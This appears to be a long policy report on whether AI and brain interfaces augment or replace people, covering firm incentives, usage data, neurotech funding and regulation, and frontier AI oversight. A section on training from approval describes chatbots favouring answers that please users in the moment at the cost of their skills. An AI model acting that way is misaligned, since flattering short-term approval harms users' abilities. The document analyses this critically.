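Testers would also have to apply these measures to whole systems, because connecting a planner, a code writer and a web browser might create an agent that exceeds the limits even if each component stays within them.

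## Commercial incentives

Limits on AI systems matter only if companies want to build products that fit within them. Many people would pay for a tool that helped them think, but employers buy much of the AI used at work, and they may gain more from replacing workers, which economists call automation, than from helping them. Automation resembles delegation, except that the employer usually decides which tasks to hand over to AI.

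### Why a firm may prefer to replace a worker

Suppose a firm pays an employee $60,000 a year and sells the employee's work for $90,000. One developer offers an assistant for $3,000 a year that raises the employee's output by 30 per cent. Another offers a system for $20,000 a year that does the whole job at the employee's current level of output.

| | No AI | Assistant | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
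| Value of output | $90,000 | $117,000 | $90,000 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the AI | $0 | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| Firm's profit | $30,000 | $54,000 | $70,000 |

The firm earns $24,000 more with the assistant and $40,000 more with the replacement. To match the replacement, the assistant would have to raise output by about 48 per cent. The firm would also have to find customers for the extra work, whereas the replacement saves a wage without requiring new customers.

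*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives reasons why managers find replacing workers with machines tempting. Wages are the largest item in almost every company's budget, and cutting costs is often easier than expanding a market. If a machine takes over a single known task, the rest of the business can stay as it is, and managers can easily measure whether the change worked. Many investors also prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

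The most profitable choice for the firm may create less value overall. If the replaced employee can find only a $30,000 job, the firm gains $40,000 and the employee loses $30,000, for a net gain of $10,000, compared with $24,000 from the assistant. But if the employee quickly found another job at $60,000, replacement would create more value, because the employee would lose nothing and the net gain would be $40,000.

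The old wage exceeds the next-best offer by $30,000, a difference economists call a rent. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that rents encourage automation, because a firm that makes its workers easier to replace can keep more of the profit for shareholders. They cite evidence that firms target tasks where workers earn rents. An assistant can instead raise wages, because a more valuable worker can ask for more money. If the employee in the example won half of the extra output as a raise, the firm's gain from the assistant would fall from $24,000 to $10,500.

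Brynjolfsson worries that workers' loss of bargaining power could become permanent. An employer cannot own what a worker knows, but it can own the same knowledge in digital form. If machines did most of the valuable work, people who didn't control the machines would depend on those who did, and would have little power to demand a larger share of what the machines produced. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by how well they imitate people.

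### What developers can charge

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine rival AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One advises trained mechanics, while the developer of another claims it makes the work so easy that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. The United States has 161,000 aircraft mechanics, with median pay of $79,000, so their employers spend roughly $12.7 billion a year on wages. A system that cut this by a tenth would save $1.27 billion a year, and its developer could charge for much of the saving. An assistant priced at $3,000 a year would bring in only $483 million even if every mechanic used it. A very good assistant could sell for more, but its seller would have to prove how much more work mechanics did with it, whereas employers already know what they pay in wages.

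According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the leading AI companies have also built their skills and sales around automation, and start-ups that depend on those companies' platforms face similar pressures. Many AI researchers see building a machine that surpasses people at everything as the field's highest goal. If buyers expect such a machine within a few years, they have little reason to invest in an assistant it would make obsolete. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt it is that close, but the incentive depends on what buyers believe.

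The three economists have little evidence about the direction of investment. According to The Hamilton Project, Acemoglu said at an event for the paper that technologies creating new tasks for people are "not the direction that AI is going." But the economists acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes and their own informal judgement.

Narrow tools are also at a disadvantage because they have a smaller market. A developer can sell the same general model to airlines, law firms and hospitals and spread the training cost over all of them, whereas a tool designed only for aviation has to recover its cost from one industry. A narrow tool may still be profitable if it is cheap to build or does something that general models do badly.

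### The case that augmentation sells

Brynjolfsson thinks firms that focus only on cutting labor costs are missing a larger opportunity. He imagines engineers in ancient Greece building machines to do every job that existed then, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have remained far below ours, because the value of cheap pots and carts is limited. Most of the value economies have created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

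Technology that makes workers more productive can increase the demand for them. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for air travel rose so much that the number of pilots grew. Brynjolfsson accepts that this may not happen again, because technologies now in development differ from earlier ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues add that an assistant can be useful long before it is reliable enough to work alone, because its user can catch mistakes. If the replacement system in the example made errors that cost the firm an extra $20,000 a year, its benefit to the firm would fall from $40,000 to $20,000, and the assistant would be more profitable. This helps sales of assistants only while AI makes costly errors that people can recognise. As models improve, employers will have less reason to pay someone to supervise them.

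Some narrow tools for augmentation are already in use. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers, which put couriers with impaired hearing at a disadvantage. In 2024 one delivery platform added a feature that converts speech to text and text to speech during calls. The customer ratings of couriers with impaired hearing caught up with those of their colleagues. Their overall performance then exceeded their colleagues', probably because they tended to have more experience. The platform did not need a general model that could plan the route or do the courier's job.

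Almost 80 per cent of US patent examiners had tried AI search features by June 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively judge that the features are good for examiners' expertise, provided that examiners spend the time saved on harder comparisons rather than on processing more applications.

The economist Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, doubts that the market is biased in the way Acemoglu and colleagues suggest. They want technology that makes workers' skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Gans replies that a skill commands a high price partly because few people have it, so a tool that spreads it may lower that price. Schools also spread skills, and nobody considers them bad for workers. He also wants a clearer account of what the market fails to price. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up his critique and argues that a technology's effects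 on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that nobody can plan.

The argument about rents partly answers Gans's objection, because a firm that replaces a worker can ignore the worker's loss. The argument shows that firms can have a reason to automate too much, but not how often that reason changes what they buy.

### How people use AI now

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) found that about half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the company's Claude models, gives some idea of how people use AI. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types, grouped under automation and augmentation. In automation, the user just gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", or asks for a result and then for changes to it. In augmentation, the user works on a task with Claude step by step, asks Claude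 to check work, or asks for help understanding something.

PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that augmentation accounted for 52 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer website in November 2025 and 53 per cent in February 2026. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software delegate more. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77 per cent of these uses as automation. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the reports classify such work.

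Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition, gives no overall split, but it shows that the product affects how much people delegate. When people used chat or Cowork, Anthropic's general work agent, to write a blog post or an article, a typical conversation had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, a programming agent, a typical session that produced a blog post contained one human message.

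These figures describe how people interact with the model, not how it affects them. A person who goes through ten drafts of an email with Claude may learn nothing, while someone who delegates a routine table may use the time saved to work on harder problems. In a survey linked to the June report, 68 per cent of about 9,700 regular users said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But Anthropic warns that people can lose skills while reporting that they are learning, and the Turkish students who used an ordinary chatbot misjudged their own learning in this way.

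The survey also found demand for both kinds of product. Over half of respondents hoped AI would collaborate with them on meaningful work, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The respondents were Claude users, who are not representative of the public, and only 12 per cent of them were women.

An assistant that makes every worker more productive can still reduce the number of workers a firm needs. If ten employees each produce 30 per cent more, eight can do the work of the original ten. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI and ten were hiring more, while only two described someone losing a job. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) points out that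 these shares do not apply to the whole economy, because the researchers chose companies for variety.

Other evidence suggests a smaller or even positive effect on employment. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 14 per cent of respondents said AI had reduced employment at their organisation and two-thirds reported little or no change. *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026) describes a rise in employment of about 10 per cent over two years at the heaviest adopters, though firms that were already growing may have been quicker to adopt AI.

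The fall in hiring could matter more for human ability than for employment. Neely describes a company that decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. But juniors learn what to question in a result by writing and defending such queries. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical posts have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that its hiring managers increasingly look for judgement. By August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck.

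Firms therefore want experienced judgement while cutting some of the jobs that build it. Each firm can hope that others will do the training, since an employee it trains may leave for a competitor. This market failure is more concrete than a general bias towards automation, and it directly affects the proposal, which depends on people who can think well without help.

### Training models on approval

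Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the chatbot for pleasing people in the moment. People compare answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Suppose a student asks for help with an equation, and 70 out of 100 people prefer a full solution to a hint. The full solution earns a higher score, so training pushes the chatbot towards full solutions. Nobody tests the student a week later, so the training data would not show whether the hint would have taught more.

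Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google, call this narrow focus "alignment myopia". They expect short-term ratings to favour answers that reduce mental effort, finish the work sooner or make users feel more capable. Such answers may weaken the expertise users need to supervise the AI. The paper reviews others' research and reports no new experiment, and it does not claim that training on approval is the only cause of lost skills. However, the theory fits trials in which people did well with an AI and then worse without it.

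Other training methods do not necessarily correct the bias. Developers can train a model to follow written principles, but they usually apply the principles to one answer at a time. They can also reward the model for completing tasks that a computer checks. But no human learner takes part in that training, so the model is not rewarded for improving anyone's ability to do the task.

A better training signal would have to include results that appear weeks or months later. Studies that track such results are hard to run on a large scale, and a change in someone's skill is hard to link to one habit of a chatbot because so much else in the person's life affects it. Denton and colleagues compare this with the history of recommendation systems, whose designers moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users came back. But people may return to a service that harms them, and a chatbot company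 that trained its models to keep subscribers would have the same problem.

Users also have good reasons to avoid effort. A plumber who wants to send an invoice does not need a lesson in bookkeeping, and might find one patronising. The incentive changes when the buyer cares about what people can do alone. A school that judged AI tutors by unaided exam results would have a reason to choose one that gives hints rather than answers, even if students rated it lower.

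### Money in brain interfaces

PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts about $4.32 billion in all-time funding for 31 brain-interface companies, including some money that investors have promised but may not have paid. Five American companies account for about two-thirds of that amount. The index also lists some companies' self-reported totals.

| Company | Total in the index | Total reported by the company |
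|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | $1.24 billion | None listed |
| Science Corporation | $703 million | None listed |
| Precision Neuroscience | $405 million | $430 million |
| Synchron | $325 million | $345 million |
| Merge Labs | $252 million | None listed |
| Paradromics | $85 million | $180 million, including federal funding |

The individual rounds for Neuralink and Science add up to the totals in the index. *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that Merge Labs announced the $252 million, while *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* (The Decoder) attributes the figure to Bloomberg.

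PL Neuro's total is probably too low because it leaves out deals that may overlap with others. Adding back a $27.5 million deal would bring Precision's funding to about $432 million, close to the company's own figure. The index also omits $104 million in loans to Science that could convert into shares, and about $210 million for StairMed, a Chinese company. At least $1.8 billion of the total dates from 2026, so funding is growing quickly.

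The whole index is still small beside spending on AI infrastructure. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together these plans come to as much as $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day, so the index equals roughly two days of the four companies' spending.

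The two sums measure different things. The index counts money companies raised over more than a decade, whereas the four technology companies plan to spend theirs in one year, mostly on buildings and equipment. Some of this spending is not for AI, and some of the data centres run assistants and tutors that people use to augment their thinking. The index omits research grants and the budgets of established medical-device makers. Brain-interface companies also need surgeons, volunteers and years of trials more than they need data centres, so they would not progress as fast as Amazon even if they spent as much.

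Comparing investments in companies is fairer. PPC Land reports that Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025, three times the index's funding total for all 31 brain-interface companies.

### Patients first, healthy buyers later

Merge Labs plans to start with people who have lost abilities through injury or disease and consider wider augmentation later, according to Particle News' *OpenAI backs Sam Altman's Merge Labs with reported $252 million seed*. This order makes commercial sense. A much faster way to communicate can justify the risk of surgery for someone like the man with ALS in the home study, but a healthy person can already speak faster than the implant allows. Regulators can also weigh a patient's risks against a clear benefit, and insurers or governments may pay for the device. Treating patients first also lets the company gather safety data and learn to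 make the device reliably.

An implant would need a much larger benefit to attract healthy buyers. By the earlier estimate, doubling a person's writing speed would save about 8 per cent of the time spent working with an AI assistant. Someone who worked this way for two hours a day would save about ten minutes a day. If their time is worth $60 an hour, the saving comes to about $2,300 over 240 working days, which is too little to persuade many people to have brain surgery.

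Devices that work from outside the head could reach healthy buyers sooner, because people can try them and then stop using them. Magnetic stimulation looks the most promising of these, if its effects on memory carry over to everyday life. Use could also spread from patients to healthy people without the manufacturer planning it, as it did with drugs for attention disorders, which some students take to study.

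OpenAI says it invested in Merge Labs because technology becomes more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly. It hopes brain interfaces will let anyone interact with AI "seamlessly", and it will work with Merge on scientific AI models. A successful interface could also make OpenAI less dependent on other companies' phones and browsers to reach its customers, although OpenAI does not mention this in its announcement.

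OpenAI has not said how much it invested in Merge Labs. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, reports that its contribution was the largest in a round that valued Merge at $850 million. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge in a personal capacity and wrote in 2017 about a merger of people and machines. He could therefore benefit from both sides of the deal, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much of OpenAI's decision to invest was business strategy.

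The investment gives little support to the idea that augmentation is an alternative to general AI. A faster connection to an AI is worth more when the AI can do more, so OpenAI has a reason to develop both.

### Pressure to keep up

Some people will adopt AI because their colleagues have. Suppose two analysts compete for one promotion, and their manager counts finished reports. If one starts delegating reports to an AI, the other has to do the same or fall behind. Once both delegate, each has the same chance of promotion as before, and both may be losing skills. The firm gets more reports, but neither analyst can stop delegating without risking the promotion.

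Denton and colleagues describe how this could spread through a workplace. As AI lets people do more, managers expect more and faster work, until a helpful tool becomes a "practical necessity". The extra work may then cause fatigue and poor decisions. In *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*, Urwin (2026) warns technology workers that they may become replaceable if they do not learn to use AI well. The pressure is not yet universal. Rike and Buchanan cite a PwC survey in which only 32 per cent of American employees used AI often.

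Practice with AI may give users an advantage. In Anthropic's data for February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in 73.1 per cent of their conversations, against 66.7 per cent for newer users. The gap was about four percentage points after allowing for differences in tasks, countries and choice of model. However, Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the early users may have been more skilled from the start.

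The longer-term users were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. If avoiding this helps explain their success, people under pressure to compete might learn to collaborate with AI rather than delegate to it. But managers who count only finished work could not tell whether their employees had learned to collaborate or to delegate unless they sometimes tested them without AI.

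### Philanthropic funding

Some tools for better reasoning have no obvious buyer. If software helps a voter recognize a misleading argument, much of the benefit goes to other citizens, so the voter has little reason to pay for its full value. Donors can fill some of the gap. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation, an American non-profit, ran a twelve-week fellowship for people building AI tools for human reasoning, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. The Cosmos Institute and a free-speech group, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, offered $1 million in grants for AI that supports the search for truth.

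Donors also pay for research. The Hewlett, Smith Richardson and Stone foundations supported the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. Donated money can also lead to commercial products. Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, two of Merge Labs' founders, had earlier co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that develops ultrasound devices for the brain.

These grants are tiny by the standards of the AI industry, but they could achieve a lot in work that companies have little reason to do. For example, donors could pay for the missing long-term study of unaided performance. The study would cost far less than training a frontier model, but a developer that ran it would risk finding that its own product made customers less capable.

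## Governments, regulators and armed forces

Companies that make implants start with patients partly for commercial reasons, but they also have little choice under the law. Regulators approve a medical device for a specific use in a specific group of people, after weighing the benefits to that group against the risks. Healthy people would currently gain little from an implant to offset the risks.

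### The American route to approval

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces, covering only devices that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputations. Before a trial can begin, the potential benefit to participants should outweigh the potential risks. The FDA notes that someone paralysed in all four limbs may accept more risk from a brain implant than someone who has lost one limb. By the same reasoning, a healthy person should accept less risk than either.

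The experience of Synchron, an American company, shows how long the process takes. Surgeons thread its device, the Stentrode, through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel beside the brain's movement area, so they don't have to open the skull. The first trial began in Australia in 2019. In 2020 the FDA designated the Stentrode a "breakthrough" device, which entitles a company to more advice and a quicker review. In 2021 the agency allowed an early feasibility study, a small trial that tests whether a device seems safe and works at all. Six people with severe paralysis took part. In 2024 Synchron reported that, over a year, the device had not killed anyone or left anyone permanently more disabled. The company still needed a pivotal trial, the larger study that provides the main evidence for approval, and in November 2025 it raised $200 million partly to pay for one.

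Six patients are too few to reveal uncommon harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular complication, the highest true rate consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence is

*highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For six patients, this is 39 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 patients with no cases. A man who can barely communicate might reasonably accept more uncertainty than that, but someone who hopes to save ten minutes a day probably would not.

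Once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, American doctors may also use it for others, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer may not promote these uses, insurers would probably refuse to pay, and a surgeon who injured a healthy customer could expect to be sued. Off-label use is much easier with magnetic stimulation. In 2008 the FDA cleared the first machine for treating depression, so a doctor can already use one to try to improve a healthy person's memory.

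To market an implant to healthy people, a company would need approval for that use. American law generally treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body, even if the user isn't ill. The FDA can still approve devices for enhancement, as it did with breast implants for cosmetic surgery. But those implants reliably do what the buyer wants, while no brain implant has yet made a healthy person think better.

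The European Union puts magnetic and electrical brain stimulators in its highest risk class even when companies sell them only for enhancement. If a stimulator has no medical purpose, its maker does not have to prove a medical benefit, but must show that it performs as intended and that its risks are acceptable. A similar rule could let other regulators assess enhancement products without treating healthy buyers as if they had a disease.

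Headsets that only record brain activity face far fewer regulatory obstacles. The FDA generally does not review low-risk wellness products if their makers avoid medical claims. Device law therefore encourages consumer companies to measure the brain rather than change it. *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves* (Leong, 2026) describes wireless consumer headphones that also work as a brain-computer interface.

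### Approval, prices and state support in China

On 13 March 2026 China's National Medical Products Administration approved NEO, a brain implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle. It seems to be the first approved implant that decodes intended movement. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* calls the approval a world first, but regulators had already approved brain implants for other purposes. The FDA approved a closed-loop stimulator for epilepsy in 2013.

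NEO helps people with partial paralysis from a neck injury to grasp objects. According to Isaacs-Thomas (2026), in *ICYMI*, it is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull, with electrodes on the brain's outer covering rather than in the brain. It has only eight electrodes, compared with 256 in the home study's speech system. This design makes the surgery less risky but gives the decoder much less data. Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* disputes the idea that China has pulled ahead. Paradromics is a competitor, but the approval does show more about how quickly a modest device can reach the market than about who has the best technology.

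Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that the university's Huashan Hospital and 11 other institutions completed 32 cases. Even if none of the 32 patients had a particular complication, the true rate of that complication could be as high as 9 per cent.

Approval rules also affect which technology a company chooses. The Chinese company Gestala is starting with ultrasound from outside the brain, partly because non-invasive devices can get approval sooner, its chief executive said in 钱童心's *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车* (2026). It plans to treat chronic pain first, then sell medical devices for the home, and only later consumer electronics.

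Official documents from Shanghai show that a national insurance code does not guarantee that public insurance will pay for a brain-computer interface. Conventus Law's *China Clears World’s First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* reports that NEO received a code within 48 hours of its approval, and describes this as completing the path to reimbursement. In *关于本市试行脑机接口相关医疗服务价格项目的通知* (2025), Shanghai's health-insurance bureau created separate charges for implanting an interface, removing it and fitting a non-invasive one, but left all three outside basic insurance for the time being. Eleven days after NEO's approval, the bureau issued *关于新增本市部分医保医用耗材目录的通知* (2026), which lists interface implants and their components as "不支付" ("not paid").

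The fees for surgery are low. Hubei, the first province to publish its prices, set 6,552 yuan (about $950) for implanting an interface and 3,139 yuan for removing one. These fees do not cover the device. According to 刘俊伶's *脑机接口商业化进程加速 5股获机构密集评级*, a commercial insurance scheme for Shanghai residents began covering 30 per cent of the cost of certain interface materials in 2026, up to 150,000 yuan. If the materials cost 300,000 yuan, the patient would still pay 210,000. A healthy buyer should expect no help from the public system, because *关于规范调整本市神经系统类医疗服务价格项目的通知* (2025), the bureau's price list for neurology, excludes services that do not treat a disease.

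On 30 June 2026 the Chinese regulator issued Announcement No. 24, its first guidance on classifying brain-computer interfaces. According to China Briefing, every implanted interface intended as a medical device belongs in the highest of three risk classes, and so do most non-invasive ones. A headset for retraining the limbs of stroke patients can qualify for the middle risk class, but only if it does not use AI to decode intentions. The regulator is concerned that an algorithm could misread a patient's intentions and cause an injury. Makers of narrow AI are therefore not exempt from the stricter rules.

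The guidance treats products for healthy people differently from medical devices. Cisema's *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices* lists "functional enhancement" among the non-medical uses that fall outside device regulation. *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices* (Wang, 2026) reports that companies must label such products as non-medical and may not claim that they improve central nervous system function. These rules make a concentration headband easier to sell but harder to advertise, because the company can't promise the better brain function that buyers want.

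Researchers also have to consider national ethics guidelines for brain-computer interface research, *脑机接口研究伦理指引* (2023), written by an AI subcommittee of China's science ethics committee. The guidelines give priority to restoring lost abilities. They allow some research on improving attention, sleep and memory in healthy people if the benefits are clear, but call for strict limits in competitive settings such as education and employment. They also advise against interfaces that replace or weaken human judgement, unless the technology has proved better than people and society accepts it. This exception would allow people to delegate decisions to such an interface even if their own judgement then declined.

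The state is also paying for development. Seven ministries want China to have two or three globally influential brain-computer interface companies by 2030. *黄浦区关于推动脑机接口创新转化服务的若干措施（试行）* (2025) offers up to 2 million yuan per project in one Shanghai district. Most approved and planned products are medical, but Fujian province's plan, *福建省脑机接口科技产业发展行动计划（2026—2030年）* (2026), also includes systems for emotion, cognition and fatigue. China therefore supports research beyond medicine, but its public insurance covers only treatment.

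### Military programmes

Armed forces have a stronger reason than health systems to improve healthy people, since most of their members are healthy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for some of the best-known work on restoring and improving abilities. Its Restoring Active Memory programme, which aimed to help service members with brain injuries, supported the memory implants that Ezzyat's and Hampson's teams tested in epilepsy patients.

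Another DARPA programme, Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, tried to make healthy people learn faster by stimulating nerves outside the brain during practice. In a study by Llanos and colleagues (2020), 36 English speakers learned to distinguish the tones of Mandarin. Stimulating a nerve in the ear helped when the researchers paired it with the easier tones, but not with the harder ones. Each group had only 12 people, and the researchers did not test whether the participants then learned the language faster.

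Air Force researchers also tried nerve stimulation, this time through the neck, on 40 service members who stayed awake for 34 hours (McIntire and colleagues, 2021). Those who received real stimulation did better on tests of attention and multitasking than those given a sham. The benefit, which could be useful on a long mission, was resistance to fatigue rather than better thinking in rested people.

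DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme, or N3, was more ambitious. In 2019 the agency chose six teams to develop interfaces that could record from and stimulate the brains of healthy service members. Service members might use them to control drones or defend computer networks. The target was at least 16 separate channels in 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. Some teams used only equipment outside the head, while others planned to send tiny particles or genes into the brain without surgery.

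N3 teams have publicly reported results for parts of such a system. A team led by Rice University used magnetic fields to activate genetically modified neurons in fruit flies, and the flies spread their wings within about half a second. Researchers at Johns Hopkins used light to detect the brain tissue movements of a few billionths of a metre that accompany neural activity. No team has publicly demonstrated a complete interface that meets the target in people, so N3 offers little evidence that healthy users will soon be able to avoid implants.

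Monitoring is easier. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million Air Force project with Neurable, the maker of the $499 headphones, to study whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. Neither partner has published results. If the headphones work, a commander could learn, before a pilot makes a mistake, that the pilot needs rest. That would improve decisions about who should fly, but not the pilot's thinking. Pilots might also hesitate to refuse the headphones, or worry that a bad reading could end their careers.

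### Brain data and the fear of coercion

Employers could put similar pressure on civilian workers. Some mining and haulage companies use headbands that detect drowsiness, which may prevent fatal accidents. An employer could use the same data to reward concentration or choose whom to dismiss. AI already creates pressure to keep up with colleagues, and brain stimulation could add to it.

*Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) discusses privacy, autonomy and inequality as objections to implants for healthy people. The seriousness of the privacy problem depends on the device. A consumer headset gives rough estimates of states such as attention or sleepiness, whereas an implant that decodes attempted speech yields actual sentences. Better models might also extract more from old recordings than people expected when they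 agreed to share them.

Hackers could do more harm with a device that stimulates the brain than with one that only records from it. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker nearby could have changed their settings. Nobody was known to have exploited the flaw. A brain stimulator could have similar weaknesses. Users also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. After Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants, more than 350 people had devices in their eyes that they might not be able to get repaired.

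Chile went furthest to protect brain data, amending its constitution in 2021 to cover brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete recordings that Guido Girardi, a former senator, had made with one of its headsets. The case showed that the protection could be enforced against a foreign company selling a consumer product.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on national laws. The EU already bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban probably covers brain signals.

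Colorado and California passed the first American state laws on neural data in 2024, followed by Montana and Connecticut in 2025. The laws differ in coverage and leave large gaps. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, and does not protect people in their role as employees. California's law does cover employees, but excludes information inferred from non-neural data. An employer there could estimate a worker's concentration from typing and eye movements without collecting what the law counts as neural data.

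Such laws could help companies sell devices, although companies may see them as a cost, especially when each state defines the data differently. Customers cannot check what happens to a recording after it leaves the headset, so a promise of privacy is more believable if breaking it carries a penalty. Rules on security and long-term support could reassure patients in the same way. There is little direct evidence that such laws increase sales, and they would not reduce unequal access, since a Shanghai patient who cannot pay 210,000 yuan would still be excluded.

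### Whether rules on frontier AI favour narrow systems

Governments might encourage narrow AI indirectly by making general AI slower or riskier to release. The main American test case is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. Developers can then volunteer to have an unreleased model assessed. If it qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the government may get access to it up to 30 days before release.

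The order disclaims any power to require a licence. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order still creates the measuring system that compulsory licensing would need. Just Security adds that the government would need authority from Congress to impose licences lawfully, and that the order cites none.

The arrangement soon looked less voluntary. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in what Brennan Center (2026) calls a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a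 De Facto Licensing System* both describe the result as licensing in practice. Harvard Law Review doubts that export law suited the government's action, so a court might not have upheld the action.

The arrangement almost certainly does not cover the narrowest augmentation systems, such as a speech decoder, a polygenic score or a program that times brain stimulation, because they cannot break into a computer network. But the order does not exempt narrow AI as such. A system that only finds software flaws could qualify, while a general model that is poor at hacking might not. Outsiders cannot check exactly which systems qualify, because the test is classified and the administration reportedly completed the framework in August without publishing it.

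Assistants and tutors are more exposed, since many run on frontier models. A company that sells an algebra tutor might have to wait for a new model, or lose access to one it already uses, even though the tutor poses no danger to computer networks. This gives the company some reason to use a smaller model or keep another as a backup. A developer could also try to remove hacking skills from a general model, as Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge. But finding software flaws draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers, so it would be difficult to remove the hacking skills without making the model worse at programming.

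For now, the order probably shifts little investment toward narrow systems. A delay of up to 30 days is short compared with the years an implant spends in trials, and older models usually stay on sale in the meantime. Investors may worry more about a sudden withdrawal like Anthropic's, but that risk is hard to price when the rules are secret.

Other rules favour general AI. A company needs no medical approval to sell a chatbot that plans a student's essay or checks a lawyer's reasoning, and nobody requires it to test how users perform once they stop using it. A company developing an implant to improve the same people's memory would need years of trials. The difference is reasonable given the risk of surgery, but it means the easiest augmentation product to bring to market is usually an assistant built on general AI.

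## Augmentation compared with pausing frontier AI

Under current American rules, a government review delays a new frontier model by weeks. MIRI thinks frontier development has to stop altogether before augmentation can do much good. Others hope augmentation will let people keep up with AI, so that development doesn't have to stop.

### Four plans that include augmentation

MIRI argues in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that the alignment problem is solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and could not reliably recognise a solution. It compares them with alchemists, who kept believing they were close to making gold. Most sciences recover from such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them. MIRI thinks a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

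MIRI therefore hopes for researchers "one or two steps beyond" Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Somewhat more able people might notice when they were rationalising, and expect an idea to work only when it would. MIRI wants people to judge their own ideas better, an ability that none of the trials of tutors, implants or stimulators measured.

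MIRI says augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because enhanced researchers could not win a race against companies that skip the alignment problem. It is also much more confident in a shutdown than in augmentation, and welcomes allies who want only the shutdown.

Aguirre would ban only AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and would let companies keep building tools. On his essay's website, Keep The Future Human, he argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and that better tools would speed up their work. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But people could still build general AI later, once they knew how to do it safely, and almost everyone would then benefit. People who are already ill might not live that long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief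 executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

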